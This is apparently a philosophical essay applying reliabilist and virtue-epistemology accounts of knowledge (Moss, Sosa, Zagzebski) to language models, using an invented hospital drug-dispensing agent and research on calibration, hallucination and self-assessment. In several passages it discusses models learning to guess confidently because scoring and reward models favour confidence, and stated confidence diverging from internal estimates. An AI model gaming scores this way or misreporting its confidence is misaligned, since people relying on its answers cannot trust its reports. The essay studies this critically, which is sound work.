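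Tang's account still needs a way to decide which cases are of the same kind, so it inherits the generality problem. He borrows William Alston's answer that the type is determined by whichever mechanism forms the credence, and he admits that this assumes there is a determinate mechanism. It is also unclear which grounds a language model has. A warning on page 180 of a patient's record is in the model's input, but it may not influence the answer. Tang's standard is demanding if everything in the input counts as the agent's grounds, but if only what influences the answer counts, an agent could escape criticism by overlooking things.

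In *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, Beddor (2026) objects that both accounts allow fully justified credences that break the rules of probability. Someone who gives 0.95 to a drug's being safe and 0.10 to its being unsafe breaks them, because the two should add up to 1. Beddor instead evaluates the credences an agent has before any evidence by their accuracy, averaged over relevantly similar situations. If a proposition is true in 75% of those situations, the most accurate credence in it is 0.75. He suggests that justification should require only the highest average accuracy the agent can achieve, so that an agent with limited abilities can still be justified. But Tang had already criticised this kind of allowance with the example of someone who can't follow a simple form of deduction. Her credence doesn't seem perfectly justified just because she could do no better. The same goes for a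 language model too weak to combine two entries in a record.

### Knowing that something is likely

These accounts concern justification. Moss (2018) goes further and argues that a credence, such as a 0.4 credence that it is raining, can be knowledge just as a full belief can. On her view, believing that it is likely to snow is having a high credence that it will snow, not having a belief about frequencies or chances. So the dispensing agent might know that the drug is probably safe for this patient without knowing that it is safe.

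Such knowledge could bear on action. In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, a review of Moss's book, Easwaran (2018) describes someone who knows only that a restaurant is probably to the left. It would be irrational for her to walk to the right, and no ordinary fact about the restaurant's location explains why, because she doesn't know any.

But Moss does not count every justified credence as knowledge. MacFarlane (2019), in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, describes her treatment of a rodeo where the organisers know that 60% of the audience climbed the fence to avoid paying. They would be justified in a 0.6 credence that Elwood, an arbitrary audience member, climbed it. But according to Moss they don't know that he is 60% likely to have done so, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the statistics. If she is right, an agent that took its 95% from the hospital's overall safety rate would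 not even know that the drug is 95% likely to be safe for this patient.

One objection is that people can know only what is true. The restaurant is either to the left or to the right, so it is unclear what would make it true that it is probably to the left. Moss answers that calling such a claim true has the same content as the claim itself, so someone who says it is true that the restaurant is probably to the left is just expressing a high credence that it is. MacFarlane raises a problem for this answer. Suppose someone has tossed a fair coin and not yet looked. She seems to know that it is 0.5 likely to have landed heads. When she looks, she will become certain either that it did or that it didn't, and she will seem to know that too. But the two claims conflict, so they can't both be true. If she now thinks she knows that heads is 0.5 likely, she has to say that her later self, who can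 see the coin, will believe something false. Likewise, a pharmacist who has seen a corrected blood test showing that the drug is dangerous must deny that the agent ever knew it was probably safe, however well the agent used the record it had.

Moss's treatment of statistics is also open to question. In *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, Greco points out that Moss wants to be able to say both that every lottery ticket is a probable loser and that the winning ticket is not. She does this by letting the meaning of such claims vary with context, but then in some contexts bare statistics do give someone probabilistic knowledge about an individual. Moss replies that we are often morally required to keep in mind that a person may be an exception. Greco agrees, but objects that this does not help to classify the difficult cases. A patient with an unusual combination of illnesses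 is probably a difficult case, because a hospital can't treat every patient as an exception.

### How well calibrated are current models?

Engineers can get a confidence estimate from a language model in two ways. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next, so engineers can read the probability it gives to its answer. They can also prompt it to give its confidence in words or as a percentage.

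According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), earlier work shows that the token probabilities of pretrained models are generally well calibrated, but post-training makes their calibration significantly worse. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, usually by having it imitate good answers and then rewarding answers that people prefer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and noticeably less so afterwards. One likely cause is that the reward models used to score answers in post-training often give confident answers higher scores, whether or not they are correct.

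Confidence stated in words is usually too high. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes scores that cluster near the top of the range regardless of performance, a tendency that post-training makes worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites evidence that, after post-training, stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that, without special training, stated confidence is worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. These findings can both be true because the first concerns calibration and the second concerns discrimination.

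Models' internal activations also seem to contain better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports that these activations carry a well-calibrated estimate of whether the model's answer is right, which a simple linear classifier can extract. The model's stated confidence varies along an almost unrelated direction in the same activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the stated confidence followed the internal estimate, calibration error fell substantially. If the dispensing agent is like this, its "95%" may poorly reflect whatever in it comes closest to a credence.

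Stated confidence can be improved without access to a model's internals. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) found that models were much better calibrated when they had to divide their confidence among the possible answers than when they gave a single figure. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models play a game in which a proper score gave them feedback on their earlier confidence. Before answering new questions, each model received a summary of how over- or underconfident it had been. Across four models and three benchmarks, this cut average ECE by 58%, which would take an ECE of 0.20 down to about 0.08. The improvement is large, but ECE alone can't show whether a model has become more like B or more like A.

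Training can improve discrimination too. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), calibration training changed how a model failed. Where it had been confidently wrong, it became uncertain, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The internal evidence suggested that the signal was already present in the pretrained model and that training mostly taught the model to express it. (Whether models can predict in advance which questions they will get right is a matter for the discussion of reflective knowledge.)

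### Why calibrated models make things up

A pretrained model can be well calibrated and still invent facts. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a calibrated model must do so. They call a model calibrated if, roughly, the statements it generates with a given probability appear about that often in real documents, regardless of how confident the model says it is.

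Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, which no pattern in the data predicts. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once. By a standard statistical estimate, about 20% of the birthdays in fresh documents will then be missing from the training data, and a calibrated model must give about that much probability to such birthdays. But nothing in the training data distinguishes the true ones from the false, and each person has one right date and some 364 wrong ones. So nearly all of the 20% goes to plausible falsehoods, even if the training data contained no errors.

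*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the argument to models that answer questions, including those that reason or search. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. They also conclude that a pretrained model that never erred would have to be miscalibrated. This doesn't rule out a system that says "I don't know" unless it is certain, and is always right when it answers. Such a system's stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its outputs would not match the distribution of real text.

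Kalai and Vempala's proof is limited in what it can show about knowledge because, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, their framework has no notion of truth. It defines a "fact" as any statement that could occur in the kind of documents the model learned from, so a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it stated a truth that Wikipedia lacks. The proof connects calibration with straying from the source documents, and it applies to error only to the extent that those documents are accurate and complete.

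Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers score models rewards guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model that is only 30% confident has an expected score of 0.3 points if it guesses and zero if it admits ignorance. Under this rule, A and B both score 700. If B declined the 500 questions on which it is only 45% confident, its errors would fall from 300 to 25, but its score would also fall, from 700 to 475. If the test instead deducted a point for each wrong answer, A would score 400. B would score 400 by answering everything and 450 by declining those 500 questions.

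## What does competence add to reliability?

The dispensing agent can be reliable and well calibrated and still be right by luck in a particular case. That happened when the hospital's database had swapped two patients' blood tests, but the patient's kidneys were normal anyway. Ernest Sosa argues that a belief is knowledge only if it is true because of the believer's reliable ability, so having the ability and a true belief is not enough.

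### The archer

Sosa explains this with an archer. Her shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows competence, and apt if it is accurate because it is adroit. A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. In an example from the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Sosa's *Epistemic Explanations*, an archer shoots skilfully, but an unexpected wind blows the arrow off course and another wind blows it back onto the target. The shot isn't apt because her skill doesn't explain why it hit.

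Sosa (2008) treats a belief as a performance of the same kind. It is accurate if it is true, adroit if the believer formed it competently, and apt if it is true because she formed it competently. He calls apt belief animal knowledge, which doesn't require the believer to have a view of her own reliability. He defines a competence as a disposition, based in the believer, that would make success highly likely in normal conditions. The account therefore still requires reliability, but it must be the reliability of the believer's ability, not of just any process that produces a belief.

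This gives Sosa a simple diagnosis of Gettier's cases. Smith's good reasoning explains why he believes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, but not why the belief is true, since Smith himself gets the job and happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. The swapped blood tests work the same way. The agent read the result competently, so its belief is adroit, but the belief is true only because both patients happened to have normal kidneys. An auditor checking whether a correct verdict was apt would have to trace it back to the patient's own blood.

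According to Sosa (2010), in *Replies to My Critics*, a belief that is correct because of the believer's competence must be correct in a way that manifests that competence. A sleeping pill's power to make someone unconscious is a simpler example. If a man swallows the pill and a falling branch knocks him out a second later, his unconsciousness does not manifest the pill's power, because the branch caused it.

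### Fake barns

A driver passes through a district where the locals have put up façades that look exactly like barns from the road. She happens to look at the only real barn for miles and believes that it is a barn. Many philosophers deny that she knows this, because she could so easily have looked at a façade and believed the same thing. Williamson's safety condition, which explained why nobody knows that a lottery ticket will lose, supports their view.

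Sosa disagrees. In an interview with Marshall (2016) in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, he said that such a driver has animal knowledge if she is alert and sees the barn close by in good light. Even with façades down the road, she has an ability to recognise barns, the conditions suit it, and her belief is true because she used it.

He supports this with the archer. Suppose she only just avoided taking a drug that would have ruined her aim, or a gust of wind only just missed her arrow. She could easily have failed, but her bullseye is still due to her skill. Duncan Pritchard accepts a similar claim about an archer who happens to shoot at the one target that nobody has sabotaged, but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the archer and the driver both succeed through ability, but the driver still doesn't know. He therefore concludes that success through ability is not sufficient for knowledge.

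The disagreement is partly about what the word "know" is for. Suppose a fault has corrupted half of the laboratory results sent to the agent, and the agent happens to read a sound one. Sosa can say that the agent knows, in his sense of animal knowledge, that the patient's kidneys are normal. A hospital that discovered the fault would still stop the agent, because it needs verdicts that could not easily have been wrong. Sosa used to deny the driver a second grade of knowledge, reflective knowledge, but according to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, he has granted her that too since 2021. Animal knowledge gives the hospital little reason to rely on the agent, although it does show that the agent succeeded through its own competence.

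### Seat, shape and situation

A good driver doesn't lose her skill when she falls asleep, but she can't drive well until she wakes up. Sosa accounts for this by dividing a complete competence into seat, shape and situation, as another review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, of his textbook *Epistemology*, explains. The seat is the skill in the driver's brain, nervous system and body, which she keeps even when drunk. The shape is her present condition, such as being awake, sober and alert. The situation includes the road surface and the lighting.

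Sosa had people in mind, so extending the division to a language model is an interpretation. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, correspond to the seat. Its instructions, the text so far and its sampling settings (which control how much chance affects its choice of words) correspond to the shape. The situation is the range of inputs and surroundings in which it works.

| Part | In a driver | In a language model | How the dispensing agent could lack it |
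|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | Skill in brain and body | Trained weights | It never learned that two drugs interact |
| Shape | Awake, sober, alert | Instructions, text so far, sampling settings | Its instructions tell it to answer after one page |
| Situation | Road and lighting | Inputs and surroundings | The laboratory starts reporting in different units |

The table helps to sort failures. An agent that does badly because of its instructions may still have the underlying skill, just as a drunk driver who swerves may still know how to drive. A missing skill calls for more training, a bad condition calls for new instructions, and an unsuitable situation calls for restricting where the hospital uses the agent.

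The fit is imperfect, however, because a model's instructions and the patient's record both reach it as text, whereas a driver's drunkenness and an icy road are plainly different things. A line in the record such as "no further checks needed" is part of the situation if the model treats it as information, but changes the model's shape if the model obeys it. The seat is also hard to locate if the agent looks up interactions in a drug database, because some of its skill then lies outside the weights. Kallestrup (2020) explores extending Sosa's framework to groups, which can be knowers over and above their individual members. If a group can have a competence, a model together with its tools may be able to have one too.

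Someone could use this scheme to excuse any failure by saying that the model has the skill and nobody has yet found the right prompt. Sosa answers that not every disposition to succeed is a competence. People select the conditions that count, according to what their community values. For example, nobody judges a driver by how she would do drunk and underwater, because nobody cares about driving in those conditions. For the dispensing agent, the conditions that count are presumably those on the wards, with the instructions it actually has.

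This reply brings back part of the generality problem. The same agent may be competent relative to all the hospital's patients and incompetent relative to those on dialysis. Sosa's appeal to what a community values resembles Heller's appeal to the concerns of the person judging, and it has a similar weakness, because people with different concerns can count different dispositions as competences. It still has an advantage for engineers, who can specify the conditions before testing the agent instead of choosing a description afterwards that suits the result.

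Sosa insists that a competence should be broad as well as reliable. In Marshall's interview, he describes an archer who shoots only when the target is a foot away. She never misses, but her competence is unimpressive. Similarly, an agent could answer only for healthy adults who need one common drug and refer every other patient to the pharmacist. It could be right nearly every time and still have little skill at judging drugs. Accuracy on the cases a system answers therefore measures only part of its competence.

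### When the success comes from a shortcut

Some systems are often right without having the skill their success suggests. Engineers call the cause shortcut learning, in which a model learns to rely on a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the task.

In an invented example, a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Most pneumonia patients come through the emergency ward, where a portable scanner leaves a small mark in the corner of every image. Of 1,000 test images, 500 carry the mark. Pneumonia appears in 450 of the marked images and 50 of the unmarked ones. A classifier based only on the mark, which predicted pneumonia exactly when the mark was present, would be right on 900 of the 1,000 images. If it assigned 90% confidence to every prediction, it would also be perfectly calibrated. At another hospital, where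 every image carries the mark and half the patients have pneumonia, it would be right half the time.

Sosa can explain what is wrong with this classifier even before it moves to the other hospital. It is competent at finding marks, not at detecting pneumonia. When it is right about a sick patient, it succeeds because of its skill with marks and the way the hospital happens to sort its patients. So even if the classifier has beliefs, its true belief that this patient has pneumonia is not apt.

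Someone could reply that the classifier is competent in its own situation, just as a driver is competent on dry roads. This reply is hard to dismiss because the driver in the barn case can't tell a barn from a façade either. She succeeds because barn fronts normally have barns behind them, and Sosa counts this among the conditions her ability requires. The classifier succeeds because the mark normally goes with pneumonia in its hospital. The difference seems to be that barn fronts go with barns almost everywhere people use the skill, while the mark goes with pneumonia in one building. If so, a skill differs from a shortcut in degree, and the difference depends on how wide a range of conditions people care about.

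The mark is still some evidence of pneumonia, since a radiologist may reasonably expect more cases among patients from the emergency ward. But she can then look at the lungs and change her mind, which the classifier can't do. Engineers can test whether the classifier's verdicts depend on the mark or the lungs by erasing the mark from some images and pasting it onto others.

For language models, the comparable question is whether a correct answer comes from recall or from a guess. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) translate several philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions on language models. They say it is an open question how to test a model's predictions under the definition based on intellectual virtue. They suggest that mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside a trained network, could help if it can separate the mechanism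 that recalls facts from the one that guesses. They cite earlier work suggesting that this separation is feasible for some models.

Fierro and colleagues also describe a simpler method, used by Biran and colleagues in 2024, which removes critical parts of a question and discards any fact the model still gets right, since the model must have been guessing. Suppose the dispensing agent correctly says that the kidneys clear a certain drug. If it still answers "the kidneys" after someone deletes the drug's name from the question, it probably relied on the fact that the kidneys clear many drugs. Fierro and colleagues call this method a step in the right direction but think that filtering out every such prediction would require a closer look at the model's inner workings.

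Even a clear view of those workings would not show whether the agent was competent. Suppose researchers found that one mechanism responds to the drug's name and another only to the form of the question. They could then tell which mechanism produced the answer, but not how often the first is right or in what conditions, and Sosa's account requires both. If the drug's name resembles those of other drugs that the kidneys clear, the agent could pass the deletion test by relying on the resemblance. Researchers would still have to test the mechanism on drugs with misleading names.

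### Whose success is it?

A language model learned nearly everything it can say from texts that people wrote, and engineers gave it the ability to learn from them. A natural objection is that the writers and engineers deserve the credit for its true answers, not the model.

Jennifer Lackey raised a similar objection about human beings. In her example, Morris arrives at the station in Chicago, asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower, and gets the right answer. He now seems to know the way, but he did very little, and the passer-by seems to deserve the credit. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) presents this as a general objection to virtue epistemology, which treats knowledge as success attributable to the knower's intellectual virtues. If the objection works, it applies to most of what people know, since they learned most of it from others.

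John Greco, who also defines knowledge as success from ability, answers with an example from football. A player receives a brilliant pass in front of an open goal and taps the ball in. The passer contributed more to the goal, but the receiver still scored it. It would be different if the receiver had been looking the other way and the ball had bounced in off his head. In *Two problems of easy credit*, Riggs (2008) distinguishes two meanings of "credit". Morris may deserve no praise for his belief, but its truth may still be attributable to him.

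Sosa's own reply to Marshall is more exact. He described a beginner whose hand an expert guides while he shoots. If the beginner decides when to let go but doesn't affect where the arrow points or how far back it is drawn, he is partly responsible for the shot being taken but gets no credit for the hit. To get any credit, he must help make the shot accurate. Likewise, someone who learns from testimony must help make her belief correct, for example by listening carefully enough not to misunderstand. A small contribution is enough, and most of the competence may belong to a long chain of other people.

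This condition also keeps the reply from counting too many beliefs as knowledge. If contributing to a belief in any way were enough, Smith would know about the coins, because his reasoning helped produce his belief, even though he contributed nothing to its being true.

Sosa's condition gives different results for different answers from a language model. Suppose the model repeats a claim about a rare drug that appeared in a single document, and would have repeated it even if the document had been wrong. The model produced the answer, but its accuracy is mostly due to the document's author. At best, the model gets the small credit due to someone who reports a sentence correctly. Now suppose the dispensing agent combines a kidney result, a dose and a patient's age, and concludes that the drug is safe for her. No author of its training text saw this patient. If the agent would have reached a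 different verdict given a different kidney result, it has contributed to the correctness of its belief. The objection is therefore stronger against recited facts than against the judgements the hospital installed the agent to make.

The engineers made the agent's disposition, but they don't get credit for each of its judgments, just as a driving instructor gets no credit for each journey her pupil later makes. Sosa, however, is stricter about artificial abilities. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he denies that the cyclist Lance Armstrong's disposition to win was still a competence once it depended on drugs. If an artificial origin were enough to disqualify an ability, a language model would have no competences. The review doubts that enhancement alone settles the matter, and suggests that it may depend on how the person uses the enhancement and how well it becomes integrated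 with her other abilities. Cycling also has rules against drugs, but no comparable rule requires a judge of prescriptions to have acquired its skill naturally.

### Does a model aim at truth?

Sosa's theory applies only to performances with an aim, because without one nothing counts as success. For belief, the aim is truth. A language model seems to have a different aim, since pretraining rewards it for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If most documents about a drug repeat the same mistake, a model that repeats it too does well by the standard of its training. Its true answers could then be like the hits of an archer who is aiming at a leaf in front of the target, and who reliably hits the target without trying to for as long as the leaf hangs there.

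Sosa denies that every aim has to be an intention. If he were wrong, the objection would be decisive. In Marshall's interview, Sosa says that our perceptual systems aim to represent our surroundings accurately because of their function, although nobody intends them to. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* describes the resulting beliefs, which Sosa calls functional. They guide everyday behaviour without being conscious answers to a question. Since 2015 he has distinguished them from judgements, in which a person intentionally tries to answer correctly through competence.

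Natural selection plausibly gave eyes such a function. Eyes that represented the world accurately helped animals to survive, so accuracy explains why animals still have them. Training could give a model such a function in a similar way if it preserved a disposition because that disposition led the model to be right.

How far correctness explains what a model learns depends on the training. It does explain this when developers reward the model for mathematical solutions that another program has verified. It explains less when they reward the answers people prefer, because confidence can earn a reward too. In pretraining, correctness matters only as far as the documents are true. So a model might have truth as its functional aim when it does arithmetic but not when it repeats popular beliefs about medicines.

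The agent's function might instead come from its use, since the hospital installed it to find out which drugs are safe. Someone could also consult horoscopes for this purpose, but horoscopes would fail Sosa's test because they are not reliable about drugs. Armstrong's thermometer has a function and is reliable, but it has no beliefs. Since Sosa's other conditions exclude such cases, an aim fixed by training or use seems sufficient for animal knowledge, as long as the system has beliefs at all.

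Aiming at truth is not enough for judgement. Sosa gives the example of a quiz contestant who wants to answer correctly and win the prize, but takes his answer to be a guess. He aims at truth without aiming to reach it through competence. A model that has learned to guess to raise its test scores is in much the same position, even when its guesses are true.

### Does knowledge need a motive for truth?

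Linda Zagzebski's theory requires more than a functional aim. According to the encyclopedia article *Virtue Epistemology*, she defined knowledge in 1996 as true belief arising from acts of intellectual virtue. She treats these virtues as character traits, such as open-mindedness, that include a motive to reach the truth. An act of virtue must also succeed because of the virtue. In her example, a conscientious judge convicts an innocent man on fabricated evidence, but someone secretly swaps him with the real murderer, so the judge sentences the right person. The judge had every virtue the case required, but those virtues don't explain why the guilty man went to prison.

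Fierro and colleagues turn this into a test for language models. A model knows a claim in this sense if the claim is true, the model believes it, and the cause of the belief is motivated only by truthfulness. The word "only" makes their version very demanding. A pharmacist who checks a prescription partly because she fears a lawsuit would not know that the drug was safe, however careful she was. Even without "only", the test would exclude any model that has no motives.

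Sosa objects that some human knowledge involves no motive either. When the lights go out, a person knows at once that the room has gone dark, whatever she cares about. Zagzebski replies that such a belief can still be appropriate because the person was not negligent. Sosa contrasts her with a locomotive driver, who deserves some credit when the train stays on the track because he could have intervened and rightly chose not to. The person in the dark room had no such freedom. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that she did have some, since she could have put on sunglasses earlier to avoid noticing the change. The reviewer still agrees that easily acquired knowledge is a problem for Zagzebski, and it does seem strange to make knowing that the room is dark depend on a decision about sunglasses.

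The dispensing agent's task is less like noticing the dark than like an inquiry, where someone must decide when to stop looking. A motive for truth clearly matters here, because it keeps a pharmacist reading after she has found an answer that would satisfy her employer. Engineers could try to train the agent to read every relevant page. If they succeeded, its verdicts could be apt without any motive, and Sosa could count them as animal knowledge where Zagzebski could not. The motive could still make a difference in cases the training did not cover. A pharmacist who wants to know the truth may telephone the laboratory about an odd-looking result, even if nobody taught her to.

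## Can an AI system have reflective knowledge, or only animal knowledge?

Sosa's higher grade of knowledge, reflective knowledge, depends on the ability to assess one's own judgement. For example, a pharmacist who telephones the laboratory about an odd result has noticed that she is badly placed to judge the drug, though she may have no view about it yet.

### From apt belief to knowing full well

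Sosa (2007), in *A Virtue Epistemology*, argues for two levels of knowledge. Animal knowledge is apt belief, which is true because the believer formed it competently. Someone has reflective knowledge of a proposition when:

1. she aptly believes it; and
2. she aptly believes that her belief in it is apt.

To assess her own belief, a believer needs the further competence of telling whether conditions are right for judging. A driver uses it when she realises that fog has made her a poor judge of what stands by the road. The dispensing agent would need to be right, through competence, about both the drug and its own ability to judge that drug for this patient. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *A Virtue Epistemology*, reflective knowledge also requires the believer to be able to defend the belief against sceptical challenges, though she need not have considered any.

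Both conditions can hold without the assessment making any difference. Suppose the agent competently assesses every verdict after reaching it and files the assessment in a log that no person or program ever opens. It would meet the 2007 conditions, if it has beliefs, but it would release exactly the same drugs without the log. Sosa addressed this problem in *Knowing Full Well* (2011) by requiring the assessment to guide the belief, as Carter and McKenna explain in *Sosa versus Kornblith on Grades of Knowledge*. An archer who tosses a coin to decide whether to shoot may still hit the target through skill, but she used no skill in choosing the shot. Carter and McKenna take guidance to mean, roughly, that a reason to distrust one's competence counts for the believer as a reason to distrust the beliefs it produces.

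*Judgment and Agency* (2015) describes the assessment as one of risk. A performance is fully apt if and only if the performer's apt assessment of the risk guides it to aptness. A basketball player who shoots from just inside his reliable range, with no idea where that range ends, may score aptly but not fully aptly. Sosa applies this to judgement, which he regards as an attempt to get the answer right aptly. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, full aptness is the highest form of success a judgement can have.

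Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, holds that reflective knowledge does not require consciousness. He reserves its highest degree for conscious reflection but recognises a lesser degree in which the assessment is subconscious. Grimm (2014), in *The Value of Reflection*, thinks this makes reflective knowledge too easy to attain. A dog probably has some implicit sense of how far to trust its eyes, and if that is enough, almost no animal knowledge will be merely animal. Grimm therefore assumes that reflective knowledge requires actual reflection. The choice between these views matters even more for software, because engineers can easily build a monitor that runs in the background.

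Sosa remarks in a footnote that the assessment need not come before the performance. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling, in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly*, reply that a later assessment cannot guide what has already happened. If they are right, asking the dispensing agent "Are you sure?" after its verdict can't turn that verdict into reflective knowledge. The question could still lead the agent to a new, better-founded verdict before it releases the drug.

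### The eye examination

Sosa gives an example, quoted in Carter's *Sosa on Knowledge, Judgment and Guessing*, of someone who has animal knowledge without making a judgement. A patient is reading an eye chart. Near the bottom he is no longer sure whether a letter is an E or an F, but the test requires an answer, so he guesses. Unknown to him, he gets that line right every year. His eyesight explains his success, so Sosa grants him animal knowledge. Sosa calls this knowledge "subcredal" because it requires only that the patient affirm the right answer aptly, not that he believe it.

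Every claim that language models know something has so far faced doubts about whether they have beliefs. But if apt affirmation is enough for the lowest grade of knowledge, a model might have it without believing anything, as long as its outputs count as attempts to answer correctly.

Sosa points out that therapy could make the patient feel surer about the small letters without giving him the kind of knowledge he has of the large ones. It could even leave him worse off. He needs confirmation that he is still reliable at that size, which the technician could give him by showing him his past results. Training that only makes a language model sound surer is like the therapy, while giving the model its audited error rates is like showing the patient his results.

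Carter denies that the patient has even animal knowledge. He compares the patient with the basketball player and with a huntress who has drunk a lot of wine and shoots at a rabbit in twilight fog. She thinks she will probably miss, but she underestimates herself and hits it. Unlike the basketball player, who has no opinion about his range, she has a belief that counts against her own shot, much as a defeater counts against a belief. Carter argues that guessing, however reliable, also comes with a defeater. He bases this on William James's idea that people who seek the truth have two competing aims, to get things right and to avoid error.

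If Carter is right, what a model has learned about itself can affect whether it knows anything else. A dispensing agent with no view of its own reliability is like the basketball player, and may have animal knowledge. An equally accurate agent that takes itself to be guessing, perhaps because it was trained on reports of chatbots making things up, would have none. A hospital might still prefer the second agent, since it is more likely to ask for help.

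### Hila's argument

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models have a kind of animal knowledge but no reflective knowledge. They learn to generalise from data and increasingly meet reliabilist standards. But someone with reflective knowledge also represents the basis on which her beliefs count as knowledge, and can revise them in light of that basis. A person can accept that transfinite numbers exist because she trusts mathematicians, or she can follow the proof. Hila thinks a model can only do something like the first. It passes on conclusions that people have already reasoned through, without access to the reasons that make them well founded. He adds that it has no access to ground truth, because people control the data it learns from and it can't evaluate evidence.

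Because Hila is an internalist about reflective knowledge, he requires the knower to have access to her reasons, whereas Sosa requires her to assess her competence. Grimm's example of spilled coffee shows the difference. Someone who works out that the coffee spilled because his knee hit the desk understands why it spilled, but has learned nothing about how reliable his eyes are. Similarly, an AI agent could cite a normal kidney result as its reason for calling a drug safe, yet have no information about how often it misreads such results.

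Hila also says that networks would have to represent to themselves the conditions through which they learn. If this means representing the network's detailed workings, people don't meet the equivalent requirement, since almost nobody can describe what their brain does when they recognise a letter. It could instead mean having coarse knowledge of where beliefs come from, such as how far to trust one's sight in the rain or the word of a politician. Perrine's *Against Kornblith Against Reflective Knowledge* argues that Sosa asks only this of people. If it is also enough for a machine, the dispensing agent might need only to recognise that it is less reliable about patients on dialysis.

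Hila argues that a full explanation of how a model reaches its outputs would help people evaluate the model but would give the model itself no reflective justification. He is right about explanations that stay with the researchers, just as an optician's understanding of a patient's eyes does not turn the patient's guesses into judgements. But the optician can tell the patient, and engineers can put what they find into the agent's instructions or train the agent on it. Hila allows that people can gain reflective knowledge of how their visual system produces colours by studying it scientifically, even though they have no inner access to the process. It would be arbitrary to accept that people can learn about themselves from outside evidence but deny that machines can.

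Information about the agent's reliability has to affect which verdicts it reaches or withholds. Telling the agent would not be enough by itself, because a model can repeat that it is unreliable about patients on dialysis and still release drugs to them. Experiments can test whether the information affects its verdicts.

### Do models assess their own competence?

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues tested models much weaker than today's, using two measures:

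- P(True) is the probability a model gives that an answer it has proposed is true.
- P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability a model gives that it can answer a question correctly, estimated without reference to any particular answer.

Kadavath and colleagues found that models judged their own proposed answers better when they first saw several of their other attempts at the same question. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer to a question. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task but were less well calibrated there. Predicted P(IK) rose when the prompt included relevant source material.

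P(True), the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being true, is weak evidence of reflective competence. Asking whether it is true that a drug is safe is the same as asking whether the drug is safe, so a model can answer without any view of its own abilities. P(IK), the probability a model assigns to knowing the answer, is at least about the model, but a model could estimate it by recognising which questions are hard for everyone.

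Suppose the dispensing agent handles 800 orders for common drugs and gets 760 right, and 200 orders for rare drugs and gets 120 right. If it states 95% confidence for every common drug and 60% for every rare one, it is perfectly calibrated. But a clerk with its past results could make the same predictions by checking whether each drug is common. The agent would show more self-knowledge if it could separate its 120 right verdicts on rare drugs from its 80 wrong ones better than an outsider with the same orders and past results. The effect of source material on P(IK) is some evidence of such self-knowledge, because the question stays the same while the model gets information that helps it answer. But the model could also have learned that questions with sources attached tend to be easier.

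*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) classes the work of Kadavath and colleagues as research on verbal calibration and distinguishes it from two other approaches. In one, researchers use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information such as confidence from a network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it, as with the models whose stated confidence barely followed their internal estimate of correctness. In the other, researchers test whether models can report their own activation patterns, as Ji-An and colleagues did in 2025. Such a report is about the model, but it describes an activation pattern rather than a competence, just as a patient who could describe the image on his retina would not thereby know that he reads the bottom line of an eye chart reliably.

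The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that proprietary models can beat people at metacognitive sensitivity on tasks such as predicting the results of American football games. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well someone's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The survey warns that these experiments often use fewer than 50 examples. An accuracy of 70% measured on 50 forecasts has a 95% margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and sensitivity is even harder to measure because it requires splitting the same few forecasts into right and wrong. Football is also a poor test of self-knowledge, because a forecaster can be more confident when right than when wrong simply by noticing which games are one-sided.

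In the survey, long chains of reasoning made models perform better but assess themselves less accurately, and training small models on the reasoning of large ones also damaged their sensitivity. So self-assessment doesn't simply improve with skill at the task, as it might if the two were the same skill. A dispensing agent that reasons for longer could make better judgments about drugs but assess its own reliability less accurately.

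The survey also reports that telling models in a prompt that they have good metacognition consistently made their expressed uncertainty match their internal uncertainty more closely. The prompt resembles the eye patient's therapy because it contains no evidence about the model's record. The improvement therefore suggests that the prompt drew out information the model already had. Rewarding models for metacognitive accuracy during reinforcement learning also helped, and this training arguably gives self-assessment a function of its own.

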